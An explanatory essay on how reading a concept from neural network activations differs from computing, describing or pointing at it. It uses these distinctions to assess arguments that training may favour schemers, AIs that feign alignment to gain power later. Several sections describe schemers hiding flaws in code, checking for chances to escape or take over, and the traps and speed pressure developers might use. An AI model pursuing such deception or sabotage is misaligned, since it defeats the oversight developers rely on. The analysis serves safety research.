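# Reading a concept out of a neural network versus computing it: two kinds of simplicity and the case for schemers

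## What is the difference between reading a concept out of a network and computing it?

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or an image, into an output by passing numbers through a series of layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer before it, multiplies them by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple nonlinear function to the sums. A common function, the ReLU, keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Training sets the weights, which are the network's parameters, and afterwards they stay the same for every input. The numbers a layer produces are its activations, which depend on the input.

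Researchers who study the inside of networks look for concepts, such as "this text is in French", in the activations. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual model. A layer's activations form a vector, and each concept has its own direction in the space of such vectors. The vector is roughly the sum of these directions, each scaled by the value of its concept on the current input. A concept represented this way is called a feature. The linear representation hypothesis is the idea that networks store high-level concepts this way.

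Researchers can test whether a concept is present in a network by training a probe. As Belinkov (2021) describes in *Probing Classifiers*, they run the trained network on many inputs, record the activations at some layer, and train a separate model, the probe, to predict the concept from them. If the probe does well, the activations carry information about the concept. Belinkov stresses that this does not show that the network uses the information, because the probe and the network are trained separately.

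A good probe also doesn't show how the network computed the concept. A concept that is easy to read may have taken one step or dozens of layers to compute. The difference between reading and computing matters to a debate in AI safety about schemers. *Scheming AIs* (Carlsmith, 2023) uses this term for AIs that perform well in training as part of a strategy for gaining power later. One argument for expecting schemers is that their goals could be simpler than the goals developers intend, but "simple" can refer to at least four different quantities.

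### Four costs of one concept

Readout complexity is how large or powerful a decoder must be to recover a concept from given activations. It depends on the layer and the kind of decoder. Shi and colleagues give an example in which two features, each usually 0 and occasionally 1, share a single activation equal to the first feature minus the second. A decoder with two ReLUs reads both features correctly except when both are 1, so its errors become negligible as the features become rarer. A linear decoder never explains more than half of the variance of either feature, however rare they are. Many researchers still use only linear probes, arguing that these imitate what the next layer could pick up. *Probing artificial neural networks* (2021) notes that the imitation is imperfect, since most steps between layers in language models are nonlinear.

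The amount of computation a concept takes is the number of operations, or of sequential steps, the network uses to make the concept available. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) borrows a measure from complexity theory called circuit depth. It treats a computation as a circuit of elementary gates that each take at most two numbers. Depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output, which measures how long the computation would take with unlimited parallel hardware. The total number of gates is the circuit's size, which measures the total work.

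Description length is how many bits or parameters it takes to specify a computation, however long that computation runs. The theoretical version is Kolmogorov complexity, which *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and halts. Carlsmith distinguishes two versions for neural networks. One is the length of the code if someone rewrote the network's algorithm in a language such as Python, and the other is the number of parameters the network uses for the algorithm.

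Pointing cost is the number of extra parameters needed to make a concept that the network already represents guide its behaviour as a goal. Carlsmith compares pleasure with wabi-sabi, the Japanese aesthetic of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may well be the more complex concept to learn, but once a mind has both concepts, it is not obvious that pursuing wabi-sabi takes more parameters than pursuing pleasure.

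### A worked example: the parity of 64 bits

The parity of a string of bits is 1 if the string contains an odd number of ones and 0 otherwise. *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning* (2023) compares it to a light bulb with several switches, each of which toggles the light regardless of the positions of the others. In this section's example, the concept is the parity of 64 bits, each an independent fair coin flip.

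An XOR gate takes two bits and outputs their parity, which is 1 if exactly one of them is 1 and 0 otherwise. A circuit can compute the parity of the 64 bits by feeding them in pairs into XOR gates, then feeding the results in pairs into more gates, until one bit is left. The layers contain 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1 gates, for a total of 63 gates in 6 layers. Doubling the input to 128 bits adds 64 gates but only one layer. *Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) contains a machine-checked proof that a balanced tree of this kind computes parity.

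These figures depend on which operations count as elementary. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (Shoshani and Shamir, 2025) shows that a network with a single hidden layer of 65 ReLU units can also compute the parity of 64 bits exactly. This works because parity depends only on the number of ones, which each unit can get by adding up all its inputs. Under the accounting of Brown-Cohen and colleagues, this single layer is no shallower than six levels, because a sum of 64 numbers is a six-level tree of two-number additions.

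A program for parity is very short. It starts with 0, goes through the bits one at a time, flips the result whenever the bit is 1, and outputs the result at the end. The same few lines handle a million bits, though they take a million steps to run. A network without loops cannot reuse instructions this way, because every gate needs its own weights. The course chapter *The XOR Problem* builds one XOR gate from three threshold units with three numbers each, so the 63 gates needed for the parity of 64 bits take 567 parameters. Which of two concepts is simpler can therefore depend on whether description length is measured for a program or for a network.

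After the last gate, a single activation holds the parity. A logistic regression probe, which converts a weighted sum of the activations into a probability, then needs only one nonzero weight and a constant offset, so readout complexity at that layer is about as low as it can be.

On the raw bits the same kind of probe gets nowhere. The natural way to score it is log loss: for each case, take the probability that the probe gave to the correct answer, and charge it the base-2 logarithm of one over that probability. A probe that ignores its input does best by always answering one half, which costs exactly 1 bit per case. Logistic regression on the 64 raw bits cannot improve on this, even with unlimited data:

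- Start with every weight at zero, so that the probe always answers one half.
- The slope of the loss in the direction of any one weight is then proportional to the correlation between that bit and the parity. This correlation is zero, because the other 63 bits leave odd and even equally likely whatever the one bit is.
- The slope for the constant offset is also zero, because odd and even are equally common overall.
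- The log loss of a logistic regression is a bowl-shaped (convex) function of its weights, so a point where every slope is zero is the bottom of the bowl.

The best possible probe of this kind therefore has a loss of 1 bit and gains zero bits from its input.

Measuring accuracy would have given a less clear answer. With only two bits, a threshold unit that computes OR agrees with XOR in three of the four cases, which looks like partial success. No straight line gets all four right, because the two inputs with answer 1 and the two with answer 0 sit at opposite ends of a square's two diagonals, which cross. Even with 64 bits, the rule "guess even if at least 32 of the bits are ones, and odd otherwise" is right about 55% of the time. Its whole advantage over chance comes from the most common count, 32, which is even. Shoshani and Shamir note that the correlation between a plain majority vote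 and parity shrinks only as one over the square root of the number of bits, but they prove that with randomly drawn weights the correlation is typically exponentially small.

Log loss removes this artefact for logistic regression, whose probabilities must rise steadily in one direction, but not for every probe built on a straight line. In the two-bit case, a probe that splits the inputs along the OR line and assigns a separate, well-chosen probability to each side gains about 0.31 bits. The decoder family should therefore be reported along with the score in any claim about readout complexity.

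The same gap appears with real images. *Learning Parities with Neural Networks* (2020) tested models on classifying the sum of one or more handwritten digits as odd or even. With one digit, linear models did almost as well as a ReLU network with one hidden layer. With three digits, the linear models did barely better than chance, while the network reached almost 80% accuracy.

### A random table and a copied bit

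Some concepts have no pattern at all. For example, a coin flip could decide whether a concept is true or false for each of the 1,024 possible settings of 10 input bits. Specifying that concept takes about 1,024 bits, because there is usually no shorter description than the full table. Finzi and colleagues present a counting argument that explains why. There are so few short programs that fewer than one in a thousand such tables has a description that saves 10 bits or more.

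Looking up an answer in the table takes few steps but many gates. A computer with addressable memory uses the 10 bits as an address and fetches the answer in one lookup. As a circuit, the lookup becomes 10 levels of switches, each choosing between two branches. *Separating Circuits* (Xu, 2021) gives the classical result that nearly all functions of *n* bits need a circuit of about 2ⁿ/*n* gates. For 10 bits, that suggests roughly a hundred gates, although the formula is only a rough guide when *n* is so small.

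A lookup table can also replace real computation. A table for the parity of 64 bits would give the answer in one lookup, but it would need 2⁶⁴ entries, about 18 billion billion. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore limit circuit size when they define depth, because otherwise a giant lookup table would make almost anything look shallow.

In the last case, the concept equals one of 64 input bits, say the seventeenth. You can describe it by giving the bit's position. It requires no computation, and a probe can read it from the raw input with one weight.

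| Concept | To describe | To compute | To read from the raw input (logistic regression) | To read once computed | To point at once computed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parity of 64 bits | a few lines of code | 63 gates in 6 layers | gains 0 bits | 1 weight, gains 1 bit | 1 connection |
| Random table on 10 bits | about 1,024 bits | 1 lookup | gains about 0.01 bits, by chance | 1 weight, gains about 1 bit | 1 connection |
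| Copy of one of 64 bits | 6 bits, for its position | nothing | 1 weight, gains 1 bit | 1 weight, gains 1 bit | 1 connection |

Parity has a short description but takes many steps to compute, while the table has a long description but takes only one step. A linear probe on the raw input fails on both, so its failure doesn't show which kind of difficulty caused it. Once the network has finished computing, a probe on the right unit succeeds equally in all three cases, so its success doesn't show how the concept was computed.

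The last column assumes that the finished concept sits in one unit and that a later part of the network can read it through a single connection. A network might instead spread the same parity bit over many units in a tangled code. Pointing at it would then take more parameters, even though the description of parity and the gates that compute it had not changed. A network might also have the unit but no connection from it to anything that controls behaviour.

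How hard a concept is to learn is a separate question from how hard it is to read out or compute. A modest network can compute the parity of many bits, but Shoshani and Shamir prove that gradient descent with small random perturbations, starting from standard random weights, makes almost no progress on learning it unless it runs for exponentially many steps.

### Why Shannon information does not separate these cases

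Shannon's mutual information is the standard measure of how much one quantity reveals about another. It is the number of bits by which knowing X reduces uncertainty about Y. If X is the 64 raw bits and Y is their parity, X determines Y completely, so the mutual information is 1 bit. It is also 1 bit if X is the output of the last XOR gate, because that output determines the parity too. For the copied bit, the mutual information is 1 bit both before and after the computation, and for the random table it is very nearly 1 bit.

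This follows from a general theorem, the data processing inequality. For any function *t*, I(*t*(X); Y) ≤ I(X; Y), so processing X can never add information about Y. Each layer of a network is a function of the layer before it, so information about the input can't increase from one layer to the next. The 63 gates therefore contribute nothing as measured by mutual information.

*A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with an army that intercepts encrypted messages. In Shannon's sense, the messages already contain the enemy's plans and decrypting them adds no information, but a reader with limited time can use only the decrypted text. The paper proposes replacing Shannon's measure with V-information, which counts only what a decoder from a fixed family can extract. V-information can therefore grow from one layer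 of a network to the next.

Finzi and colleagues trace the difficulty to the assumption, made by both Shannon information and Kolmogorov complexity, that the observer has unlimited computing power. One of their examples is AlphaZero, which learned to play board games at a superhuman level from the rules alone. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so by the classical measures the finished player contains very little information. Like parity, the player has a short description, but producing it from that description takes an enormous amount of computation.

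### What "simple" can mean for a goal

Someone who calls one goal simpler than another may be using any of the four measures, and the ranking can depend on which one they use. A goal that follows from a short rule, like parity, may take a long computation to evaluate in each new situation. A goal made up of arbitrary exceptions, like the random table, may take many parameters to store but almost no time to apply. If the network already computes both concepts for other purposes, these differences in computation and storage may no longer affect which one becomes its goal, and the remaining difference is how hard each concept is to point to.

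Suppose a linear probe needs only one weight to find "what the developers want" in the activations at one layer of a model. This shows that the concept is easy to read at that layer, but not how many parameters and steps the model used to compute it, or whether making it the model's goal would take more parameters than giving the model a different goal. Anyone who claims that training will favour a schemer because its goal is simpler has to specify which of these quantities training tends to keep low, and give evidence about that quantity.

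## Which kind of cost do the arguments about schemers turn on?

A schemer and a model that shares its developers' aims can earn reward by behaving identically throughout training, so the reward alone can't determine which of them training produces. Inductive bias is a training method's tendency to settle on one of several equally successful solutions. In *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) gives the example of a network that learns to tell blue objects of one shape from red objects of another. When someone swaps the colours, the network still sorts by colour, although sorting by shape would have fitted the training data equally well.

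The simplicity argument and the speed argument each use one such bias to predict whether training will produce schemers. Hubinger defines simplicity as the length of the code needed to write down the algorithm in a model's weights, and speed as the amount of computation needed to run it. These definitions measure description length and computation, not readout complexity.

### A model as the sum of three parts

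Hubinger's simplicity argument divides a model into a world model, which holds its knowledge, an optimisation procedure, which finds ways to reach a goal, and the goal itself. The complexity C of the whole is then roughly a sum:

C(model) ≈ C(world model) + C(optimisation procedure) + C(goal)

He doesn't expect real models to be this tidy, but he thinks the conclusions carry over. He also assumes that training is varied enough that a model can score well only if it fully understands what the developers want. All successful models then need about the same knowledge and the same planning ability, so they differ only in the complexity of their goals. Hubinger compares the simplest goal available to each of three kinds of model:

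- An internally aligned model has the developers' objective written into it, so its goal is as complex as that objective.
- A corrigibly aligned model has a goal like "do what these people want" and uses its world model to find out what that is. Its goal has to pick out the right people or instructions in every situation.
- A deceptively aligned model, which is Hubinger's term for a schemer, can have any goal about the long-term future, such as making paperclips. It reasons that pleasing the developers now will let it make more paperclips later.

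As developers ask for more complicated things, the aligned models' goals need longer descriptions, but the paperclip goal does not. Hubinger concludes that the schemer is the simplest of the three models once the developers' objective is complex enough.

An audience member objected to Hubinger that a schemer must be more complex, because it needs both its own goal and an understanding of training. Hubinger replied that the schemer needs more computation but not more complexity. Its weights contain a general ability to work out what the developers want. The answer appears only in the activations, and the model has to derive it again each time it runs. On this account, a schemer is simpler to describe than an aligned model, although running it takes more computation.

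A probe for "what the developers want" should therefore succeed on both models, since a schemer that plays along must represent the developers' wishes somewhere in its activations to act on them. The probe's accuracy doesn't show how each model computes the concept or what it uses the concept for, which is where the two differ.

The size of the schemer's advantage also depends on what the developers ask for. Carlsmith points out that the objective may be much simpler than "act in accordance with human values", such as collecting gold coins during the current episode (the stretch of activity that a reward covers). Hubinger and his co-authors have themselves suggested that the goal of predicting the next word accurately is about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. When the objective is this simple, a schemer has little to gain from a simpler goal.

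### Three meanings of "simple"

Carlsmith finds most discussions of simplicity too vague and separates three meanings. Two of them, program length ("re-writing simplicity") and parameter count ("parameter simplicity"), are the versions of description length already introduced. The third, "trivial" simplicity, just means high probability.

Re-writing simplicity depends on the choice of language. Theorists often ignore this because an interpreter written in one general-purpose language can run programs written in any other, so the choice changes a program's length by at most a fixed amount. Carlsmith isn't sure the fixed amount is harmless here. It could easily matter, since one of his estimates puts the difference between two goals at 50 bits or less, and an interpreter for a language like Python takes far more.

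Carlsmith mostly uses parameter simplicity because it doesn't require choosing a language and it measures a resource that the network has in limited supply. The two measures can disagree, as they do for the parity of 64 bits.

Carlsmith illustrates trivial simplicity with a murder in a town of a thousand people. If each resident is equally likely to be guilty, "the murderer is a man" has a probability of about one half and takes about one bit of evidence to establish. "The murderer is a man with brown hair and a dog" is less probable and takes more bits. A hypothesis with probability *p* takes log₂(1/*p*) bits. In this sense, "schemers are simple" means only that schemers make up a large share of the models that could come out of training.

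Hubinger begins with a counting argument of this kind. Many long-term goals lead to scheming and only a few goals count as aligned, so it takes fewer bits to specify that a model is one of the schemers. But even if there are billions of possible schemers, every one of them could have a longer algorithm than the simplest aligned model. Carlsmith thinks the counting argument is stronger without any appeal to simplicity.

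*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) makes a related objection. If "simple" means "having a short description" in a language that gives short descriptions to likely outcomes, then "simple" just means "likely", and a goal sounding simple to people is no evidence that training will produce it. To avoid this circularity, a simplicity argument has to measure simplicity independently of likelihood, for example by counting parameters, and then show that training favours models that are simple by that measure.

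### From representing a concept to pointing at it

Suppose the developers want their model to be honest. Carlsmith estimates how many parameters a schemer could save by leaving the concept of honesty out of its goal. He takes a model with a trillion parameters and assumes that at most 1% of them, or 10 billion, represent concepts as complex as honesty. If the model knows at least 10,000 such concepts, each takes at most about a million parameters. A schemer with a one-parameter goal would then save at most 999,999 parameters, or about a millionth of the model.

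The million parameters is an average, and honesty could take more than that. A network may also compute honesty partly with machinery it shares with everything else, so it is hard to say which parameters belong to the concept. Carlsmith still considers the figure conservative, and notes that a large dictionary has about 500,000 words. With that many concepts, the average would fall to 20,000 parameters.

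A schemer has to know what honesty and reward are in order to pass for a model that cares about them. Since every capable model already has these concepts in its world model, only the extra complexity of using one of them as a goal can distinguish the models. The relevant quantity is therefore C(goal | world model), the complexity of the goal for a system that already has the world model, rather than C(goal). Carlsmith credits Hubinger and his co-authors with making this point themselves in 2023.

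This weakens the argument from the sum of three parts. The internally aligned model looked complex because its goal contained a second copy of something its world model already represented. If training can make the existing representation guide behaviour, the model needs no second copy. Carlsmith thinks this reuse may add very little complexity, as in his example of pleasure and wabi-sabi.

Hubinger's corrigibly aligned model already works this way, since its goal acts as a pointer to part of the world model. But he thinks the pointer is hard to get right. He compares the model to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees. The rule is short and usually picks out the mother, but it fails if the duckling sees a human first. Similarly, a model might learn to do whatever a particular person says, or to maximise a number in a particular computer, and varied training would reveal cases where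 each goal differs from what the developers want.

How long the pointer must be depends on how the world model stores the right concept. Hubinger assumes that every successful model fully understands what the developers want. If that understanding is stored in one unit or one direction of the activations, a goal can refer to it directly. If the model instead assembles it from many separate facts each time, the pointer has to specify how to combine them and could be long.

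### The database picture

Carlsmith asks why it should take more parameters to point to a complex concept than to a simple one, since the goal only has to point in either case. One possible answer treats the world model as a numbered database in which the concepts that take the fewest parameters come first. A pointer is then an entry number, so pointing to a more complex concept can take more digits. In his illustration, pleasure takes 23 parameters and is entry 15, while wabi-sabi takes 10,000 parameters and is entry 125,355.

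Even in this picture the difference is small. In binary, 15 takes 4 digits and 125,355 takes 17, so concepts that differ by almost 10,000 parameters have pointers that differ by 13 bits.

The weak point of the picture is the order of the entries. Carlsmith notes that someone would still have to explain why concepts that take little space to store are also easy to look up. An efficient filing system would give the shortest numbers to the entries used most often, and a model that spends its training answering people's questions may use the concept of honesty far more often than many simpler concepts.

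Real networks also don't have entry numbers. If a concept has its own direction in a layer of 10,000 activations, a later unit can read it with at most 10,000 weights, one for each activation, whether the concept took one step or fifty layers to compute. The complexity of a concept may therefore have no effect on how many weights a later unit needs to point to it.

Carlsmith restates the simplicity argument so that it no longer relies on this link. Suppose the developers' goal is entry 12,634 and reward is entry 35,364. Many different goals would motivate scheming, and if even one of them is among the first 100 entries, it takes at most 7 bits to point at, compared with 14 for the developers' goal and 16 for reward. Carlsmith considers this probably the best version of the simplicity argument. It requires only that there be many schemers' goals, so that at least one is likely to take very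 few bits to point at, and the goals needn't be simpler concepts.

He also sets an upper limit on the advantage. Suppose the model has 2⁵⁰ concepts that could serve as goals, which is about a million billion. Fifty bits are enough to give each concept its own label, so an efficient code averages at most 50 bits per label. If the simplest goal of a non-schemer has a label of roughly average length, and each bit takes one parameter, then pointing at that goal takes at most 50 more parameters than pointing at the schemer's goal with the shortest label. Fifty parameters are one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

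The number of concepts hardly affects this result, because halving it removes only one bit. The assumption that the network points to concepts efficiently matters more. In the example with 10,000 activations, a pointer could take 10,000 parameters instead of 50. Still, if the pointers to all concepts were equally long, the schemer would have no advantage.

### Is a 50-bit advantage small?

The answer depends on why training would favour simplicity. One of the two possibilities Carlsmith considers is that a simpler algorithm frees up parameters that the model can use to earn more reward. In that case, 50 bits is a tiny advantage, since 50 spare parameters in a trillion would hardly change how well the model performs.

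The other possibility is that training favours simple algorithms regardless of reward. Carlsmith mentions the Levin bound, a theoretical result that the probability of randomly drawing parameters that implement a function *f* is at most about 2^(−K(*f*)), where K is Kolmogorov complexity. If a model's probability really halved with every extra bit, a 50-bit advantage would make the schemer about a million billion times as likely, and even the 7-bit advantage in the database example would make it 128 times as likely.

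Hubinger describes alignment researchers as some number of bits "underwater", meaning that training favours schemers by that many bits and developers have to make up the difference. A modest measure such as combining several models might be enough to make up 10 bits, but 10,000 may require developers to change training fundamentally. He says it is unclear which number is closer to the truth.

So a simplicity advantage that amounts to a negligible share of the model's parameters could still shift the odds decisively. Carlsmith doesn't assume that training picks models in proportion to their simplicity. He also suspects that the Levin bound may be nearly uninformative, because in any probability distribution the more likely outcomes can be given shorter codes. What training favours is an empirical question.

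If training were strongly biased towards simple goals, and "maximise hydrogen" happened to be the simplest long-term goal, training should produce schemers that want hydrogen, even if all the training tasks were about gold coins. Carlsmith doubts this. In most accounts of scheming, the model ends up with a goal connected to its training, such as collecting gold things forever. Concepts that matter in training may become easier to point at, which could explain this connection, but the same would then be true of the developers' goal and reward, which matter in training more than almost anything else.

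A schemer behaves well in training partly so that its goal will survive. If training keeps replacing that goal with simpler ones anyway, behaving well won't protect the goal, and the model has less reason to scheme.

### The speed argument

Hubinger grants that schemers are slower. An internally aligned model pursues its objective directly, while a schemer has to reason from "I want gold coins in the long run" to "I should do what training rewards for now" before it can start on the task.

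Part of a schemer's extra work is predicting what good performance in training will lead to, so that it can decide whether to play along. Carlsmith thinks this is probably easy for a capable model. Checking whether the time has come to escape or take over is harder, especially if developers set traps. He compares the model to someone planning a crime in a surveillance state where the police regularly stage fake opportunities and control much of the information people receive. The model has to check enough to avoid being caught, but checking uses capacity it needs for its task.

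A schemer may also try to undermine its developers while they are still in control, for example by hiding flaws in the code it writes. Carlsmith compares this to spying on the Manhattan Project, where sabotage was harder to get away with than pretending to be loyal. A schemer can avoid this difficulty by doing nothing suspicious until it has a real opportunity, but it is less dangerous until then.

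For a rough estimate, Carlsmith imagines a network with 1,000 layers that performs at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. He assumes that deciding to play along takes at least 10 steps, and that the model can't start working towards reward until it has finished them. The decision then uses about 0.1% of the available computation, not counting any checking for opportunities. The schemer's simpler goal saves at most a million parameters in a trillion, or 0.0001%. Carlsmith concludes that the loss of speed probably outweighs the gain in simplicity.

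The 0.1% is a share of the sequential steps, so it measures depth. It is also the share of total operations only if the network computes nothing else while the model decides whether to cooperate.

### How many parameters is one step worth?

Parameters and steps are different resources, so comparing them requires an exchange rate. One way to write it is as a combined score, where the model with the lower score is the one that training favours:

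score = parameters + λ × steps

Here λ is the number of parameters that count as much as one step. If a schemer saves a million parameters and takes 10 extra steps, it has the better score only when λ is below 100,000. If it saves only 50 parameters, Carlsmith's lower estimate, λ must be below 5.

Carlsmith compares the percentages directly, which assumes that 1% of the parameters counts as much as 1% of the steps. In his example, a trillion parameters and 10,000 steps give a λ of 100 million. The first estimate then favors the aligned model by a factor of 1,000, and the second by a factor of 20 million. These margins are large, but they depend on an exchange rate that was assumed rather than measured. Carlsmith calls the calculation hazy and invites people who know more about network architectures to improve on it.

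Hubinger expects training to put much less weight on speed. Developers build larger models because models that can do more computation find simpler algorithms that generalise better. He supports this with double descent, in which a network's error on new data can rise as the network grows, until it is just large enough to fit its training data, and then fall again. The smallest network that fits the data can therefore be one of the worst at generalising. Hubinger infers that strong pressure towards speed would make models uncompetitive.

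However, this evidence doesn't cleanly separate speed from simplicity. Hubinger uses network size to measure how much computation a network can do, but a smaller network also has fewer parameters to store an algorithm. Carlsmith adds an objection from the researcher Rohin Shah that current language models don't fit their training data exactly in the first place.

Some researchers have proposed changing the exchange rate deliberately, so that training puts more weight on speed and produces fewer schemers. The combined score helps to show what this could achieve. Consider three designs:

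- An honest model stores the developers' goal and pursues it.
- A schemer with a simple goal works out what the developers want each time it runs. It saves parameters but takes more steps, so a large enough λ puts it behind the honest model.
- A schemer with a stored disguise keeps the developers' goal ready for training, along with its own goal and a test for when to switch. It has more to store than the honest model and also has to run the test, so it does worse at any positive λ.

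Putting more weight on speed therefore matters mainly for the schemer with the simple goal. Carlsmith suggests putting models under time pressure, limiting their computation, making them plan in text that people can read, and setting traps that take more thought to detect. He warns that some of these measures come close to using less capable models.

Hubinger also considers penalising the average amount of computation instead of the maximum. This would favour models that use as little computation as possible on every input. He expects it to discourage scheming on easy inputs, where the extra reasoning is unnecessary. On hard inputs that require long reasoning anyway, scheming might still be the easiest way to do well.

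### Memory, parallel processing and reasoning in text

Carlsmith's estimate assumes that the model decides whether to play along for each input. A model with a memory could decide once and store the conclusion. Carlsmith replies that a stored conclusion takes up space, much like a stored goal, so the model would need less computation but a longer description. Training might also strengthen the stored rule "do well in training" and discard the long-term goal that led to it, so the model would no longer be a schemer. The result of the check for opportunities is harder to store because it can change from one situation to the next.

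Parallel processing weakens the estimate further. In Carlsmith's imaginary network, 10 steps correspond to one layer out of 1,000. If the parameters are spread evenly, that layer has a billion of them. If the schemer's reasoning uses a thousandth of the layer while the rest works on the task, it adds no delay and takes up only a millionth of the network's operations. It also uses a million parameters, as many as the schemer could save under Carlsmith's higher estimate.

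Reasoning in text changes the numbers again. Carlsmith's network runs once per input, but a reasoning model runs once for every token (a word or piece of a word) it writes. If it writes 1,000 tokens, it can perform about 10 million steps in sequence. A single 10-step decision is then 0.0001% of the total, the same share as the million parameters. The model can also refer back to its text instead of repeating the decision. But if it has to write the decision out, a 20-token sentence makes up 2% of the text, and developers might read it.

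*Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* (2025) applies the speed argument to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek trained by reinforcement learning to reason in text. The post quotes Carlsmith's estimate, and its author guesses that speed costs don't matter for models like this one, because their training leaves a lot of slack. The author proposes a test that starts with a model whose reasoning begins with a short passage of scheming, and gives a 75% chance that a similar amount of training would fail to remove the passage, even with a mild penalty on length.

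The post's title reflects other considerations. Reasoning models learn most of what they know from human text, which rarely shows someone working hard on a maths problem as part of a secret plan. The same weights also produce quick answers and long chains of reasoning, so good behaviour in one may carry over to the other. Partly for these reasons, the author's estimate of the probability of scheming fell from about 25% to about 15% for the first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold.

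One reader disputed the post's description of OpenAI's models, pointing to a version that reasons at great length about what the reward might be. The author answered that these examples came from test environments designed to encourage rule-breaking, and agreed to limit the claim to ordinary training environments. If so much reasoning about reward can survive training, training doesn't reliably remove reasoning just because reasoning takes time.

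The speed argument also assumes that the extra reasoning is pure waste, though some of it might improve performance enough to justify the extra computation. *Physics of RL* (2026) uses a simplified mathematical model to study when reinforcement learning favours explicit reasoning about reward over skills that fit only particular tasks. In its simulations, training is more likely to favour reasoning about reward as the tasks become more varied, provided that this reasoning improves performance on average and carries over between tasks at least as well as the specific skills do. The model leaves out penalties on long reasoning, and a commenter argued that it should also account for the difficulty of learning to seek reward.

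These simulations concern reward-seekers, which needn't be schemers. A model whose final goal is reward also has to work out what earns it. A schemer's additional work is to derive its interest in reward from some other goal and to watch for opportunities. The speed argument against schemers is therefore weaker when the alternative is a reward-seeker than when it is a model that does the task without thinking about reward.

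### When goals and reasoning don't come apart

Hubinger assumes in his sum that schemers and aligned models have the same optimisation procedure. Carlsmith questions this, because a schemer has to reason about when to act aligned and when to stop, and that reasoning may take parameters of its own. In a network without loops, every additional operation needs weights. If pointing at a simpler goal takes 50 fewer parameters, a schemer loses that advantage once its extra reasoning needs more than 50 dedicated parameters.

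A defender of the simplicity argument can plausibly answer that a capable model can scheme using the general planning machinery it already has. But the model can't use that machinery for the task while using it to scheme. A schemer therefore needs either extra parameters for separate machinery or extra computation to use the shared machinery.

Belrose and Pope reject the idea that a trained network has a separate slot for its goal. They quote the researcher Beren Millidge, who argues that full separation is inefficient because the model has to keep information that is useless for its current goal in case it helps with another. A network that specialises in its actual tasks can take shortcuts. On this view, a model has many habits that suit particular situations, and a "goal" is a label people use to summarise its behaviour.

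Even a system with an explicit internal objective may not pursue it the way a schemer would. Belrose and Pope imagine a hospital planning system in which a language model proposes surgical plans, a classifier scores each one for the risk of a malpractice lawsuit, and the system picks the plan with the lowest score. If the model proposes enough plans, they expect the system to pick strange ones that exploit the classifier, such as repeatedly cleaning the operating room without ever operating. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital's management into cancelling surgeries, although that would also prevent lawsuits.

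If a model has no goal slot, the complexity of its goal can't change while the complexity of everything else stays the same. A simpler goal might require different habits throughout the network, and only the description length of the whole model would matter. On the other hand, current AI agents can plan how to carry out unfamiliar tasks described in words, which suggests that they have at least some planning ability that works for many goals. This doesn't show how far that ability is separate from a model's own lasting motives.

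*The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (2025) compares motivations without assuming a goal slot. Besides schemers, it considers fitness-seekers, which want to be selected by training or want something close to that, such as reward. It also considers kludges, which are collections of separate motives that together earn high reward. One general motive may take fewer parameters than a large collection of special ones, so simplicity could favour schemers and fitness-seekers over kludges. Speed could favour kludges because their habits apply directly. It could also favour fitness-seekers over schemers, because a fitness-seeker doesn't need a further reason to want selection.

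The post also notes that discussions of simplicity have usually considered only the goal, not all the weights involved in pursuing it. Counting all the weights can change the result. A schemer needs circuitry to detect when to stop pursuing reward. If that situation never comes up in training, removing the circuitry would make the model simpler without lowering its reward, and would turn the schemer into a reward-seeker.

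A follow-up, *clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* (2026), stresses that schemers, fitness-seekers and kludges can all behave identically in training and very differently afterwards. It also notes that the original model leaves out the important possibility that AIs will change their motivations by reflecting on them, or by influencing one another once they are in use. If they do, the simplest goal at the end of training may not be the goal that matters later.

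### Differences too small to affect training

Carlsmith's best guess is that schemers' speed disadvantage outweighs their simplicity advantage, but he doubts that real training is precise enough for either to matter. A saving of 0.1% of computation or 0.0001% of parameters could easily have less effect than stopping training a little earlier or giving the model more room to write out its reasoning.

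This objection works best if simplicity and speed matter because they help a model earn reward. It works less well if training favors simple or fast algorithms independently of reward. Such a bias could choose between two models with exactly equal rewards, and 50 bits could then matter a lot. To evaluate the arguments, researchers would need to know both how large each cost is and how strongly training responds to it.

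The following table lists the cost behind each argument and whether readout complexity can stand in for it.

| Argument | Cost it depends on | Does readout complexity stand in for it? |
|---|---|---|
| A schemer's goal is shorter to write out | Description length of the goal | No. A probe can read a finished concept equally easily whether its description is short or long |
| More goals lead to scheming than to alignment | Share of successful models that are schemers | No. The share concerns all possible models, and a probe examines only one |
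| The goal that is cheapest to point at is likely to be a schemer's | Pointing cost | Partly. A concept that is hard to decode is probably harder to connect to behaviour, but an easily decoded one may still lack that connection |
| Schemers have to do extra reasoning | Sequential steps, or total operations if the reasoning runs in parallel | No. The conclusion can be easy to read however much work came before it |
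| Extra reasoning needs its own machinery | Parameters of that machinery | No. A probe shows that a result is present, not how many weights produced it |
| Models have no separate goal slot | Description length of the whole model | No. A probe tests one concept at a time |
| The loss in speed outweighs the gain in simplicity | Parameters and computation, with an exchange rate between them | No. Readout complexity measures neither cost and gives no exchange rate |

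## How is ease of readout measured?

Researchers can measure readout complexity directly using a model's activations, some labelled examples and a probe, although it is a poor substitute for the quantities that matter in the arguments about schemers. A probe's score depends on the probe as well as the activations, so it means little unless researchers specify the kind of probe they used.

### V-information

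Xu and colleagues build this specification into the definition. They start with a set V of allowed decoders, such as all logistic regressions or all networks of a certain shape. Each decoder *f* takes an input *x* and assigns a probability to every possible value *y* of the concept, written *f*[*x*](*y*). The V-entropy of a concept Y given an input X is the average log loss of the best decoder in the set:

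H_V(Y | X) = inf over *f* in V of E[ −log₂ *f*[*x*](*y*) ]

E is the average over pairs of inputs and concept values in the data. The infimum, "inf", is the lowest value that decoders in the set can reach or approach. Logistic regression, for example, can approach zero loss by making its weights larger but never reach it.

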